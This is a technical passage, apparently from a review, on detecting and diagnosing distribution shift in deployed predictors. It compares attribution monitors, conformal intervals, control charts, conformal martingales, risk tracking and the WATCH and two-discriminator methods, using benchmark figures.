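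Mougan and colleagues also give a counterexample to treating such alarms as a sign of error. In it, y = x1 + x2 plus noise, with x1 spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x2 between 1 and 2. In the new condition, the two ranges are swapped. The predictor x1 + x2 is still exactly right, and the distribution of its predictions is the same. But the Shapley value of x1 shifts from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5. The classifier can therefore separate the two sets perfectly, which produces the strongest possible alarm even though the error is unchanged.

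For a linear predictor that uses all its inputs, each Shapley value is just the corresponding input shifted and rescaled, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives the same result on either. In the artificial example, attribution monitoring therefore raises an alarm in the harmless condition A and none in condition B. Mougan Navarro shows that comparing the model's Shapley values with those of a second model trained on new labels can reveal concept shift, but this can't be done before the labels arrive.

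The experiments in Mougan Navarro's thesis mostly measure sensitivity to a change in the inputs. In one, the correlation between two inputs grew gradually while their relation to the output stayed fixed. The attribution monitor's score had a correlation of 0.99 with this growth, compared with 0.96 for a classifier on the predictions and 0.18 for a classifier on the raw inputs. This set-up does not link a higher score to a larger error. In another experiment, people from a group absent from the training data made up a growing share of census records. The correlation with that share was 0.98 for the attribution score and 0.99 for a plain Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs. So the main argument for using attributions is that they ignore irrelevant features and identify which contributions changed.

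### Do prediction intervals warn of failure?

Many predictors give a range with each estimate. A 95% prediction interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and the share of true values that actually fall within their intervals is called coverage. If intervals widened whenever errors grew, their width could be used to detect growing errors without labels.

Conformal prediction offers the strongest guarantee. In its simplest form, the engineer sets aside some labelled reference data for calibration, computes the predictor's absolute error on each sample, and takes roughly the 95th percentile, q. The interval for a new input is the prediction plus or minus q. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time if the calibration and new samples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as with a random split of one dataset. A new operating condition breaks this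 assumption. In condition B of the artificial example, q is about 0.98 and the interval would contain the true value only about 25% of the time.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 ways of producing such intervals on seven public engineering datasets. They compared a random split with a soft shift and a hard shift. Under soft shift, the new data skew towards one end of a physical variable such as temperature but still overlap the reference data. Under hard shift, the new data come from a range or regime that is missing from the training data. They tuned every method on reference data only, as an engineer would have to.

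The table shows seven of the methods. Width is the average interval width under hard shift, as a fraction of the output's full range.

| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
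| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Simple conformal, boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 where it answers | 0.36 |

On random splits, the four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Under hard shift, mean coverage ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 among the 11 methods that give an interval for every input, which are all but the weighted one. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how these 11 ranked. Soft shift reduced coverage less on average, but most methods had coverage 0.05 to 0.10 lower in their worst subgroup than overall. In three of the datasets, that subgroup was the part of the new data furthest from the reference condition.

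### Why the intervals fail

A decision tree splits the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each, so its prediction and interval stop changing beyond the last split. In one dataset relating a building's heating load to its share of glazing, the training data stopped at 25% glazing. At 40%, the tree-based methods still predicted about 22.8 kWh/m², as they had at 25%, but the true average was 25.4 and coverage was between 0.02 and 0.04. Conformal calibration cannot fix this, since it widens the interval by an amount learned where the predictions were good. A tree would do rather well in condition C of the artificial example, because the true effect of x1 also stops growing there.

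A Gaussian process fits a smooth curve and assumes that outputs at nearby inputs are correlated. Far from the data, its estimate returns to a default value and its interval widens, so it achieves coverage through wide intervals. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one version's intervals covered every true value under hard shift, but they were twice as wide as the output's whole range and so of no use to an engineer.

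How fast the intervals widen depends on the kernel, the function that sets how quickly correlation fades with distance. The reference data cannot show which kernel suits the region beyond them. Using these data to choose the kernel cut the conformal Gaussian process's coverage from 1.00 to 0.54 on the turbine and raised it from 0.25 to 0.72 on the buildings.

Tuning in general had the same problem. Across methods, datasets and repetitions, the rank correlation between improvement on reference validation data and improvement on test data was 0.33 for random splits, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned version beat the default settings in 49% of cases.

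A deep ensemble trains several neural networks from different starting points and widens its interval where their predictions differ. Under hard shift, the rank correlation between its interval width and its actual error had a median of 0.65 over the datasets. The ensemble ranked its errors fairly well, but its intervals were too narrow, so coverage was only 0.60. An operator could use such widths to decide which samples to send to the laboratory first, but the widths do not give the size of the error. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a correction learned from reference data would hold in the new condition. The simple conformal method gives every interval the same width, so its widths cannot indicate larger errors.

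Calibration can also underestimate errors before any shift. In the aircraft engine data, each engine contributes many rows. When Lawal and colleagues drew the calibration rows at random, the same engines appeared in training and calibration, which made the calibration errors too small. The simple conformal method's coverage on new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and from 0.90 to 0.78 in its worst subgroup. Assigning each engine entirely to either training or calibration avoids this problem.

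### Abstaining as an alarm

Weighted conformal prediction adjusts the calibration for covariate shift. It gives each calibration sample a weight w, again the ratio of new to reference input density. The new input x receives a weight too, and its share of the total is

w(x) / (w(x1) + … + w(xn) + w(x)).

If this share exceeds 5%, no finite interval can reach 95% coverage, so the method returns an infinite interval, which amounts to abstaining. With equal weights, this happens with fewer than 19 calibration samples. Unequal weights have an effect similar to having fewer samples, because a few heavily weighted samples carry most of the information. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how many equally weighted samples the calibration set is equivalent to.

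Under hard shift, the method abstained on an average of 85% of points. The next table shows its abstentions alongside the growth in prediction error, taken as the median over the other 11 methods.

| Dataset | New condition under hard shift | Growth in error | Abstained | Coverage where it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | older than 28 days | 3.6 times | 97% | 0.67 |
| Heating load | 40% glazing | 5.6 times | 100% | – |
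| Power plant output | hottest quarter of hours | 1.4 times | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht resistance | higher speed relative to length | 70 times | 100% | – |
| Ship's gas turbine | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times | 100% | – |
| Aircraft engine life | unseen type of fault | 1.4 times | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air-quality sensor | first winter | 2 times | 68% | 0.95 |

The first five datasets involve extrapolation, where the new inputs lie outside the reference support. The method abstained on 98% of these points. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response because the calibration data contain no information about errors there. The few answers it gave were not always safe. On the concrete dataset, it answered for about eight points per repetition and covered two thirds of them.

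The abstention rate is a crude alarm for error. The power plant and the aircraft engines had the same growth in error, but the method abstained on 95% of points for one and 37% for the other. The method also abstains when calibration data are scarce, even if nothing has changed. On a random split of the small yacht dataset, with an effective sample size of 19, it abstained on 31% of points. Under soft shift, it abstained slightly more often with the exact weights than with estimated ones (28% against 26%), so better density estimates would not solve this.

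In the engine and air-quality datasets, the new inputs largely overlap with the reference data, and the problem is concept shift, which Lawal and colleagues call conditional shift. The weighted method returned results for 63% of the engine points and 32% of the air-quality points, with coverage of 0.97 and 0.95 respectively. These results are good, but the method's guarantee does not hold here, because weights based on inputs cannot correct a change in P(Y|X). The other methods also did better here than under extrapolation, with mean coverage of 0.81 compared with 0.46. The concept shifts in this benchmark were milder than the extrapolation, but two datasets are too few to suggest that this is usually the case.

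The air-quality data come from a roadside device in Italy, whose cheap sensors estimate carbon monoxide. Lawal and colleagues trained the models on data from before 1 December 2004. The Gaussian process's coverage was at least 0.93 on held-out hours from that period, but its monthly coverage fell to between 0.69 and 0.74 from December to March. The drop began in the first winter month, so validation on the preceding months did not reveal it.

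### Rescaling intervals from unlabelled readings

Unlabelled data can sometimes correct a model's intervals if engineers know how the condition changes. In *MoRF-AST*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-lane bridge deck with sensors at 40 points. Their models estimated the bending and twisting forces elsewhere on the deck, with an interval around each estimate. The training data mixed nine traffic patterns, while each new condition consisted mainly of one, such as night traffic or overloaded lorries.

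The correction uses past readings from the installed sensors to estimate one number, α, the scale of the bridge's response relative to the training data. (This α has nothing to do with a false-alarm rate.) If α is close to 1, the intervals stay as they are. Otherwise the method stretches or shrinks the uncertainty around the same estimate, multiplying its variance in each direction by

α(1 + ρ) / (1 + αρ),

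where ρ measures how much the sensors reveal about that direction. If α is 4, a direction that the sensors cannot observe has its variance multiplied by 4. With ρ = 9 the factor is only 1.08, because the sensors already determine the response well.

Feng and colleagues measured the average gap between actual and intended coverage over intervals from 10% to 90%. Across eight new traffic conditions, the correction reduced this gap from 0.054 to 0.024 for their own model, and to 0.026 with only 25 past events. But the same correction increased the gap from 0.135 to 0.154 for a deep ensemble and from 0.084 to 0.102 for a mixture model. Under heavy traffic, their own model's intervals were too narrow and needed widening, while the other two models' intervals were already too wide.

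The method therefore assumes that the bridge and its sensors still behave as they did in training, that the change is mainly one of scale, and that the intervals are wrong in the direction the method corrects. It adjusts only the intervals, so it cannot fix estimates that have become biased. Feng and colleagues obtained α from the sensor readings, but they needed the true forces, which their simulation also supplied, to check whether a given model's intervals were too narrow or too wide in the new traffic.

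## How can a few late labels show that the predictor has failed?

In condition B of the artificial example, no monitor of the inputs can do better than chance, but one or two labels are usually enough to reveal the failure. Each label gives a residual, the true value minus the prediction. In the reference condition the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a control chart with limits at three standard deviations raises an alarm when a residual falls outside ±1.5. While the predictor still holds, this happens about once in 370 labels. In condition B the standard deviation is 3.04, so a single residual falls outside the limits with probability 0.62, and at least one of three does with probability 0.95.

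The same chart gives the right result in the other two conditions. In condition A the residuals are as small as before, so alarms stay rare. In condition C they are close to −6, and the chart raises the alarm at the first label.

Smaller failures take longer to detect. Suppose a fault shifts every residual by 0.5, or one standard deviation. The three-sigma chart then needs 44 labels on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does better because it adds up small deviations in the same direction. If z is the residual divided by its normal standard deviation, the chart computes

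C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + z(t) − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds 5, with a mirror-image sum for negative residuals. It detects the same shift after about 10 labels, and its false alarms come about once in 465 labels.

These figures assume independent, normally distributed residuals. The 0.5 in the formula suits a shift of about one standard deviation, but engineers rarely know in advance how a predictor will fail. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises CUSUM for making such strong assumptions about the data before and after the change.

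### Detectors for a stream of errors

Each label shows only whether a classifier's prediction was right (0) or wrong (1). In *Learning with Drift Detection*, Gama, Medas and colleagues track the error rate p over all i labels so far and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i). Their method, DDM, stores p and s from when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by twice the stored s, and declares a change when the excess reaches three times the stored s. The classifier then retrains on the labels that arrived since the warning.

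Because p averages over the whole history, DDM reacts more slowly the longer it runs. If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time for 1,000 labels and then 50% of the time, DDM declares a change after about 50 more labels. If the error rate jumps after 10,000 labels instead, DDM needs about 150. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which avoids this slowdown by keeping only a window of recent results. ADWIN drops the older part of the window when the two parts' averages differ too much, and it has proven bounds on its rates of false and missed alarms.

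Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, object that most earlier detectors give users no control over how often false alarms occur. Their chart computes a moving average that favours recent results,

Z(t) = 0.8 Z(t − 1) + 0.2 X(t),

where X is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The alarm sounds when Z exceeds the long-run error rate by L standard deviations of Z, and simulation supplies the L for a chosen average time between false alarms. With an error rate of 10% and one false alarm per 400 labels, L is 3.36 and the limit for Z is about 0.44. Starting from its usual level, Z crosses that limit after three errors in a row.

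However, Ross and colleagues' printed formula for one false alarm per 1,000 labels gives an L of only 1.91 at the same error rate. This can't be right, because rarer false alarms require a higher limit. Users should check the value by simulation.

### Why repeated checks inflate false alarms

Repeated tests of the residuals raise false alarms just as daily tests of the inputs do. Suppose the engineer adds each new label to the data and tests again, at the 5% level, whether the mean residual is still zero. With normal residuals, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% after 10 checks and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows. The three-sigma chart also has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 1,000 labels from a predictor that has not failed.

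One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried giving check number i a share proportional to 1/i², which leaves the hundredth check with 0.0006% of a 10% total. The resulting confidence bounds were much looser than those of the betting methods described next, because the correction does not account for successive checks reusing nearly all the same data.

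### Betting against a healthy predictor

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a monitor whose total false-alarm probability stays bounded however long it runs. It first gives every labelled sample a score, such as the absolute residual. When the nth score arrives, the monitor computes a conformal p-value,

p = (number of larger scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n,

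where θ is a random number between 0 and 1 and the new score counts as equal to itself. A small p means an unusually large error. If the samples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so p is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the residuals, and successive p-values are independent. (Vovk and colleagues rank scores in the opposite direction. The version here follows Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, who also add weights to allow for covariate shift.)

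An imaginary bettor now starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Before each label, the bettor chooses a function f that is never negative and whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. Once p is known, the bettor multiplies the capital by f(p). Vovk and colleagues use f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5). When ε = −1, this becomes 1.5 − p, so the capital grows when p is below 0.5. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) uses a much bolder bet in one simulation, f(p) = 0.15 p^(−0.85).

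Suppose the monitor has 99 reference scores and receives four labels in condition B, with θ equal to 0.5 each time. The second residual, 0.6, is smaller than the first new score and about 23 of the reference scores, so p is 24.5/101, or 0.243.

| Label | Absolute residual | p | Cautious factor | Cautious capital | Bold factor | Bold capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.005 | 1.495 | 1.50 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
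| 2 | 0.6 | 0.243 | 1.257 | 1.88 | 0.50 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.005 | 1.495 | 2.81 | 13.8 | 93 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.053 | 1.447 | 4.07 | 1.81 | 169 |

While the predictor still holds, f(p) averages 1, so the expected capital after the next label equals the current capital. This makes the capital a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. This is because a bettor who stops on reaching c still has an expected capital of at most 1, so c times the probability of reaching c cannot exceed 1.

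If an alarm is raised when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%. The bold bettor reaches 100 at the fourth label, while the cautious bettor needs at least 12 labels because the capital can grow by at most 50% per label. The bound fails if someone picks the bet after seeing the p-values, so Vovk and colleagues split the capital between ε = −1, 0 and 1 and redistribute 1% of it at each step.

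They tested this on models trained to predict the quality scores of white wines. The monitor received 1,000 further white wines, then red ones. With an alarm threshold of 100 and signed residuals as scores, the median delay was 55 red wines for a neural network, 70 for a random forest and 156 for support vector regression. With absolute residuals, the delays grew to 88, 222 and 720, and at least a quarter of the support vector regression runs produced no alarm.

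Signed residuals can be the worse choice when errors are large in both directions, as in condition B. Their p-values would pile up near 0 and near 1, so a straight-line bet would win about as often as it lost. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect could split the capital between both scores.

### Changes after a long healthy run

The bettor usually loses money while the predictor is healthy. The capital averages 1 only because of rare, very large wins. In a typical healthy run, the cautious bet loses about 4% of its capital per label and the bold one about 65%. After ten healthy labels, the bold bettor has about 0.00003 left, and the four labels in the table would raise this only to 0.005. Vovk and colleagues simulated their mixture of bets for a million healthy observations and found a median capital of 10^(−1720).

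They therefore also use a CUSUM version, which divides the current capital by its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a limit γ. If the predictor still holds, the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least γ. This guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality, because a false alarm will eventually occur, and early false alarms can be common even when the average is high.

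Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that both designs can still be slow. The plain martingale's delay can grow in proportion to the length of the healthy run, and the CUSUM version's delay can grow like √γ. Mixing several bets doesn't solve this, because a long healthy run moves nearly all the capital to the bets that lost least, and those may be the wrong ones for the change that follows. They instead start a fresh mixture at every label and add up the results with fixed weights. If the weights sum to at most 1, the probability of ever raising a false alarm at a threshold of 1/α is at most α.

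In a simulation where the mean moved by 1.2 standard deviations, the restarted version detected the latest changes about 350 times faster. For a version that also learns its scores from the data, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay after T healthy observations approaches log T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distributions before and after the change differ. For this shift the divergence is 0.72, so the delay is about 10 observations when T is 1,000 and 19 when T is a million. No method with the same false-alarm guarantee can achieve a shorter delay in the long run. The theory assumes independent observations, but plant data are rarely independent. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new samples in shuffled batches, but this removes only the dependence within a batch.

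A martingale tests whether the data have changed, but a change in the residuals may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier under two slow drifts, only one of which raised the error beyond the tolerance, and the martingales behaved much the same in both. They also found that, without reference scores, the martingales did not detect a shift that was present from the first label, because the new data were exchangeable among themselves.

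### Tracking the error itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test directly whether the expected error has risen by more than the tolerance ε. From labelled reference data they compute an upper confidence bound U on the reference error. As labels arrive in the new condition, they update a lower bound L(t) on the average error since deployment. The alarm sounds when

L(t) > U + ε.

L(t) comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. A false alarm can happen only if U or the sequence is wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the engineer checks after every label.

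The loss must be bounded, because otherwise a single large error could dominate the average. For soft sensors, the loss can be a count of how often the residual exceeds a limit. In the artificial example, the share of residuals outside ±1.5 rises from 0.3% to 62% in condition B.

Suppose a classifier is wrong 10% of the time in the reference condition and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the limit is 15%. In a simulation with 1,000 reference labels, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that U was about 2.5 points above the measured error. With that gap, L(t) has to exceed about 17.5% to trigger an alarm, so the monitor will almost never detect a rise to 16%.

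Zhang and colleagues approximate the number of labels needed when the error is constant from the start. With a 2.5% false-alarm probability for L(t), a classifier that is now wrong 30% of the time needs about 140 labels, and one that is wrong 20% of the time needs about 2,100. These figures assume that the engineer tuned the bound to the new error rate in advance. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

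These labels let the monitor ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images. With a tolerance of 10 points, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though it was the mildest distortion to a human eye. Motion blur and added zigzag lines were visible but not consistently harmful.

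Averaging since deployment makes the response slow, so Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. If each test has level δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, but the probability of ever raising a false alarm is no longer bounded by δ.

### Adding model-made labels

Zhang and colleagues extend this monitor to cases with few true labels and many unlabelled inputs. A second model, which may be the deployed predictor itself, supplies artificial labels. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, estimates the error as

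η × (error against artificial labels, unlabelled samples) + (error against true labels, labelled samples) − η × (error against artificial labels, labelled samples).

Suppose η = 1 and the deployed classifier disagrees with the artificial labels on 24% of 1,500 unlabelled samples. On 100 labelled samples, it disagrees with the artificial labels 25% of the time and with the true labels 30% of the time. The estimated error rate is 24 + 30 − 25 = 29%. If both sets of samples come from the same distribution, the two rates of disagreement with the artificial labels cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if those labels are poor.

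Good artificial labels reduce the random variation in the estimate. The method sets η from past data only, and keeps it close to zero when the artificial labels carry little information. Using artificial labels also widens the range of a single estimate, which can now fall anywhere from −η to 1 + η, and this loosens the bound. The method is faster only when the reduction in variation outweighs the looser bound.

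In the experiments, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled samples. The permitted false-alarm probability was 25%, which is high. The table gives the approximate step at which each monitor raised its alarm.

| Task | Error passes the limit | True labels only | With artificial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with growing noise, labels from a larger network | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Same images, squared loss, labels from the deployed model itself | – | 790 | 760 |
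| Language model answering harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

In the first task, a monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the test. Artificial labels shortened the delay of 200 steps by only about 40. For the language model, the gain depended on the labelling model. With GPT-4.1, the strongest one tested, the alarm came at step 450, which cut the delay by about a third. An inaccurate labelling model gave about the same delay as true labels alone if η could adapt, and sometimes a longer delay if η stayed at 1.

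The monitor had still used 760 true labels when it raised the alarm in the first task. It needed that many partly because the noise grew slowly and partly because the monitor averages over the whole period since deployment, so an abrupt failure should take fewer labels to detect. Zhang and colleagues also found earlier alarms on a simulated radio receiver, where one known pilot symbol per block served as the true label and 32 data symbols were unlabelled.

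*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) describes a test that bets directly on predictions for the unlabelled samples. This can speed up testing even when the predictions are poor and unlabelled samples are few. But a detected change can be attributed to P(Y|X) only if the input distribution has stayed the same. In condition A the input distribution changes, so the test could report a concept shift where there is none.

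### Late labels and selected labels

The bounds of Podkopaev and Ramdas remain valid when labels arrive late or in batches, but the alarm comes later. Suppose a laboratory takes a sample every eight hours and reports the result a day later. In condition B, a control chart would have three results within about two days. Collecting the labels for a risk monitor that needs 140 would take almost seven weeks.

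Zhang and colleagues also tested their monitor with labels that arrived only at every kth step. Between labels, the monitor used a score computed from the inputs in place of the loss. It raised the alarm earlier than a monitor that used only the true labels, but its false-alarm guarantee depends on an assumption about how often the score is wrong, and the operator cannot check that assumption without labels.

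The problem is more serious if the laboratory tests only selected samples. Suppose a predictor is wrong on 30% of suspicious samples and 5% of the rest, and one sample in ten is suspicious. Its overall error is 7.5%, but if operators send only suspicious samples to the laboratory, the monitor measures 30% and raises an alarm although nothing has changed. Artificial labels do not help, because their correction would also be based only on suspicious samples. The experiments above do not show how large this bias is in practice, because their labelled samples were drawn in the same way as the rest.

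If the laboratory tests every suspicious sample and a random tenth of the others, the operator can get an unbiased estimate of the error rate by counting each tested sample from the second group ten times. A single error can then count ten times as much, so the bounds widen and the monitor needs more labels. Weighting cannot correct for samples that have no chance of being labeled. If a factory scraps every part that its classifier rejects, it gets no labels that could show whether the classifier has begun to reject good parts. To measure that error, the factory has to inspect a few of the rejected parts at random.

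## Can a monitor tell a change in the inputs from a change in the relation?

Labels that arrive late can show that the error has grown, but the right repair depends on the cause. If the relation has changed, the predictor needs refitting on new labels. If only the inputs have changed and the predictor is still accurate on the new inputs, it may need no repair. If the inputs have moved to a region with almost no reference data, the operator needs samples from that region, because the old data cannot show whether the relation holds there.

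Cai and colleagues tested a remedy matched to each cause on US census data, using classifiers that predict whether a person has a job. A classifier trained only on people aged 25 or under was right for 66% of the general population, and training data from all ages raised this to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. A classifier trained in West Virginia did badly in Maryland because it did not use education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, without any training labels from Maryland. The paper reports only the matching remedy for each shift, so it does not show how a mismatched one would have performed.

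Hindy and colleagues either degraded the camera images in their runway simulator or moved the aircraft to a new airport, then measured the mean squared error of the aircraft's estimated position and heading. Before either change, this error was 0.17.

| Cause | No repair | Retraining, equal weights | Retraining, more weight on recent images | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
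| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.225 | 0.759 |

A new camera barely helped at the new airport, whereas retraining helped in both cases. Hindy and colleagues note that their shifts do not fit neatly into the categories of covariate and concept shift. The experiment therefore supports finding the cause of a shift in general, but it provides little evidence about telling these two types apart.

### Can the new inputs explain the residuals?

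Prinster and colleagues' monitor, WATCH, extends the conformal martingales of the previous section. A plain martingale grows when new residuals rank unusually high or low among the reference residuals, which can happen even if the relation hasn't changed. Suppose residuals are about 3 units at high load and 1 unit at low load, and the plant ran at high load for 10% of the reference samples. If it now runs at high load 60% of the time, then 60% of the new residuals rank among the largest tenth, and the martingale grows quickly.

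WATCH corrects for this by giving each reference sample a weight, the ratio of new to reference input density. In the example, high-load samples get a weight of 6 and low-load samples a weight of 0.44. The monitor scales all the weights, including the new sample's own, so that they add up to 1. It then computes

p = (total weight of larger scores) + θ × (total weight of equal scores),

where the scores and θ are as before and the new score again counts as equal to itself. High-load samples now carry 60% of the weight, so p is uniform again and the bettor can expect no profit. If the capital still grows, either the relation has changed or the weights are wrong.

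The density ratio comes from a classifier trained to distinguish reference inputs from new ones and updated with each sample. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability c of being new, the ratio is c/(1 − c). A second martingale tests only the inputs, using each input's distance from its nearest neighbour as the score. WATCH starts without weights and adds them when this second martingale crosses a threshold. The diagnosis depends on which martingales raise an alarm.

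| Martingale on residuals | Martingale on inputs | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Alarm | Mild covariate shift, corrected by the weights |
| Alarm | No alarm | Concept shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |

The rule in the last row is the least reliable. If conditions A and B of the artificial example occurred together, both martingales would raise an alarm, and the operator would blame the inputs although the coefficient of x2 had changed. Jourdan noted that input monitors depend on most changes in the relation also shifting some input. Where that is true, this rule will often give the wrong cause.

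Under condition C, exact weights would put nearly all the weight on the new sample itself, so p would be close to θ however large the residual was. The weighted conformal intervals described earlier become infinite in this situation. WATCH sets θ to zero in such cases, which makes p very small and lets the capital grow. An alarm is sensible here, but like a disagreement monitor's alarm, it does not show that the error has grown.

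### How quickly WATCH responds

Prinster and colleagues trained neural networks on three tabular datasets, then created a concept shift by altering the labels according to some of the inputs. They compared WATCH with the risk tracking of Podkopaev and Ramdas, used here to track how often true values fell outside their prediction intervals. The table gives the average number of samples before an alarm, over 200 runs. The strict guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%, while the looser one keeps false alarms at least 20,000 samples apart on average.

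| Dataset | WATCH, strict | Risk tracking, strict | WATCH, looser | Risk tracking, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as risk tracking under the strict guarantee, but its lead was much smaller under the looser one and disappeared on the bike data. The comparison is also uneven, because risk tracking responds only when the error rises.

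Unweighted martingales were just as fast, with delays of 115, 192 and 170 samples, but the weights reduce needless alarms. When the medical data shifted towards younger and better-educated people, the prediction intervals still covered enough true values, but the unweighted martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. On mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the unweighted martingale.

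There is less evidence for the diagnoses. Prinster and colleagues show the average paths of the two martingales on the medical data for one example of each kind of shift. These averages fit the rule, but they do not show how often a single run would give the right diagnosis.

A poor density ratio can also trigger the alarm. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm when it used logistic regression, which could not separate the old inputs from the new, but it handled the same shift well with a neural network. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) gives a way to check from incoming inputs whether a proposed ratio makes the reference inputs resemble the new ones. However, the method requires a ratio fixed in advance, and WATCH keeps updating its own.

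### A correction to the theorem

WATCH's limit on false alarms rests on a theorem that successive p-values are independent. The first four versions of the paper said this held for any data distribution if the weights were exact. The fifth version withdraws that claim and gives a counterexample with three yes-or-no observations, where the third depends on the order of the first two. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but even with exact weights, a bettor who bets on the third p-value only when the second is below one half gains 8.3% on average. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Claude Opus 5, a language model, to review the theory.

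The corrected theorem adds the condition that an observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Independent samples satisfy this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments. Plant readings usually violate it because they depend most on the readings just before them.

The guarantee also may not hold exactly for the version that Prinster and colleagues ran. Once that version starts using the weights, it compares every new sample with the same fixed reference set, so the p-values can be dependent even if the samples are independent. For an exact guarantee, the operator would need fresh reference data for each test or an extremely large reference set.

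### Two classifiers for two kinds of change

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measures the two kinds of change separately and does not use the predictor at all. The monitor pools equal numbers of samples from a reference window and a recent window. It then trains two classifiers to guess which window a sample came from, one from the inputs x and the other from x together with the label y. The loss of each classifier is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct window) on held-out samples, which is ln 2, or 0.69, for pure guessing. From the two losses the monitor computes

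I = ln 2 − (loss with x)

D = (loss with x) − (loss with x and y).

I measures how well the inputs identify the window, and D measures how much the label adds. If the relation is intact, the label has the same distribution in both windows for a given x, so it gives no further information about which window the sample came from. D is therefore zero in theory, however far the inputs have moved. If the inputs have not changed and the labels are noise-free classes, D/ln 2 equals the share of inputs whose label has changed. Oda (2026) proves both results in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*.

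With unlimited data, the artificial example would give these values:

| Condition | I | D | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | Only the inputs have changed |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | The relation has changed |
| C | almost 0.69 | 0 | Incomparable |

The report for condition C follows from the fact that I + D cannot exceed ln 2 when there are only two windows. If the inputs identify the window almost perfectly, the label adds almost no information, so D would be near zero even if the relation had changed completely. Oda therefore has the monitor report "incomparable" whenever I exceeds 0.9 ln 2, or about 0.62, and advises the operator to collect data or reset the reference. The 0.9 is a design choice, but 0.8 and 0.95 led to the same decisions in the benchmark below because none of its shifts came close to the limit. Oda's *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) applies the two measures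 to learned representations, and there rotated images did reach the limit.

A more familiar way to compare two conditions is to train a model in each and test it in the other. The resulting exchange score can rise because the relation changed or because the models extrapolate poorly, and it doesn't separate the two. In a simulation where Oda moved the two conditions' inputs apart without changing the relation, the exchange score rose from 0.001 to 0.346, while D stayed within 0.002 of zero.

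A poor classifier for x can make D look too large. Oda constructed a case in which only the spread of the inputs changed. A linear classifier could not detect this from x, but y happened to reveal it, so D was 0.024 when it should have been zero. Using boosted trees removed the false signal. More samples also help. With two relevant inputs among many irrelevant ones, random forests reliably distinguished the two kinds of shift with up to 64 inputs when each window had 1,000 samples, and with up to 256 when each had 12,000.

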